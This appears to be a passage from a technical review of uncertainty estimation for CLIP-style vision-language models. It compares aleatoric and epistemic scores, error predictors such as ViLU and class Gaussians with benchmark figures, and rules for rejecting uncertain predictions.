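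False alarms are a particular concern for machines that move. A robot can often do the same job in several ways, such as reaching around a cup on the left or on the right. If every plausible version of its control model assigns the two equal probability, the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with "a pet", and either action will do. The robot has a reason to stop and call for help only if the versions disagree. The same reasoning applies to a car that could safely pass an obstacle on either side.

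*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) splits the variance of the predicted actions in this way to detect failures in robots that follow written instructions. The robots' models output movements rather than match scores, so the paper is relevant to CLIP mainly as an example of the same decision.

### Filtering training data

A team cleaning a web dataset wants to remove captions that fit almost any image and keep rare images that the next model needs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have useless captions, another 50 have good but rare images, and a filter removes the 50 pairs with the highest uncertainty. The filter removes the useless captions if it uses a perfect ambiguity score, but all of the rare images if it uses a perfect epistemic score. With an even mixture of the two scores, it removes about 25 of each.

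The damage can then build up, because a filter based on the next model will probably remove even more of the rare images. Ju and colleagues point out that under-represented groups are at particular risk.

So far, only reasoning supports this claim. Testing for the failure would require comparing models trained on differently filtered data, which Ju and colleagues' curation test didn't do.

### When the only choice is to answer or reject

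Many systems can respond to uncertainty only by withholding the answer, and for them the cause of the uncertainty may not matter. If an error carries a loss of 20 and a rejection a loss of 5, the best rule is to reject whenever the probability of an error exceeds 25%. An ambiguous image and an unfamiliar image with the same probability of error should therefore be treated the same way. *JUCAL* likewise recommends using total uncertainty for prediction tasks, and *FUSE* aims for a single score that equals the probability of a wrong answer.

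Total uncertainty here has to mean the real chance of an error, including the epistemic part that a single model's softmax can miss.

Simple scores can work very well for rejecting uncertain searches. *Distribution-Alignment Bridge for Uncertainty-Aware Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2026) ranks searches by the margin between the best video and its closest competitor. On MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, Recall@1 was 56.2% for searches in random order, 85.6% for the quarter with the largest margins and 94.0% for the top tenth. The margin doesn't indicate why the other searches are uncertain, but a program that only rejects them doesn't need that information.

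ViLU, a method from Lafon and colleagues, learns to predict CLIP's errors directly. It takes CLIP's embedding of the image, the embedding of the predicted class and a mixture of all the candidate texts, weighted by cross-attention between the image and each text. A small network turns these three vectors into a probability that CLIP's label is wrong. It learns from CLIP's correct and incorrect predictions, and the loss gives errors extra weight when they are rare.

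Lin and colleagues instead reduce CLIP's image embeddings to 128 dimensions and fit a Gaussian to the labelled training images of each class. For a new image, they compute the log density under every class's Gaussian and apply a softmax. The final confidence is the average of the predicted class's softmax value and CLIP's highest probability. Ten labelled images per class were enough to beat the other methods on ImageNet.

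The next table gives the share of wrong predictions that each method accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct ones. Lower is better. Both papers used CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, and each has its own softmax baseline.

| Test images | Softmax, Lafon and colleagues | ViLU | Softmax, Lin and colleagues | Class Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.3% | 47.4% | 71.4% | 55.3% |
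| Flowers-102 | 68.0% | 5.1% | 61.1% | 4.9% |
| Food-101 | 63.3% | 28.5% | 63.0% | 34.0% |

Both methods improve on the softmax. Across Lafon and colleagues' 13 classification datasets, ViLU let through 29.9% of errors on average, compared with 70.6% for the softmax and 65.1% for BayesVLM. The candidate texts matter to this result. On ImageNet, ViLU's AUROC was 0.787 with the image alone, 0.888 with the predicted class added and 0.895 with the full design. On captions from the CC12M web collection, where the candidates change from batch to batch, the values were 0.740, 0.889 and 0.952.

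These gains depend on labelled examples of the task. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M and applied it to 12 other datasets, it missed 68.6% of errors, compared with 70.5% for the softmax. They describe ViLU as consistently better in this test, but it missed more errors than the softmax on four of the datasets, including cars, where it missed 84.1% compared with 73.4%.

The class Gaussians have a similar limit. With Gaussians fitted to ImageNet, Lin and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.862 on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the benchmark, but 0.688 on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where the softmax reached 0.761. The softmax over log densities may be part of the reason. Like a softmax over cosines, it depends only on differences, so log densities of −100 and −102 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do −500 and −502, even though the image is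 then far from both classes. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' impression, from looking at ImageNet examples, that the score mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty.

A rejection score does not identify the right remedy for the images it rejects, as CLIP's results on the EuroSAT satellite images show. CLIP labels only about 36% of these images correctly. At the same threshold, the class Gaussians accept 16.4% of its errors, compared with 88.0% for the softmax. By a rough calculation, accuracy on the accepted images would be 76%, but the program would reject more than half of the collection. Using labelled images to detect CLIP's errors works so well because its embeddings contain much of the information needed to avoid them. Most of the rejected images are therefore probably not ambiguous given the embedding, and a small classifier trained on the same labels would be a better remedy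 than sharper images or a human reviewer for each one.

A program can also keep two scores and combine them only for the decision to reject. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, do this for a model that infers people's intentions from images or video and text. They calibrate one score, a, as the probability that the inputs don't match each other, and another, e, as the probability that the answer is wrong although the inputs match. The total risk is

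a + (1 − a)e

If *a* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.2, the risk is 0.44. The program can base rejection on the total risk and still use the larger of *a* and *e* to choose between better inputs and a better model. Gao and colleagues call *a* aleatoric uncertainty, but they trained and tested it on images paired with similar, incorrect texts. Such a mismatch differs from ambiguity, where a text like "a pet" matches the cat and the dog equally well.
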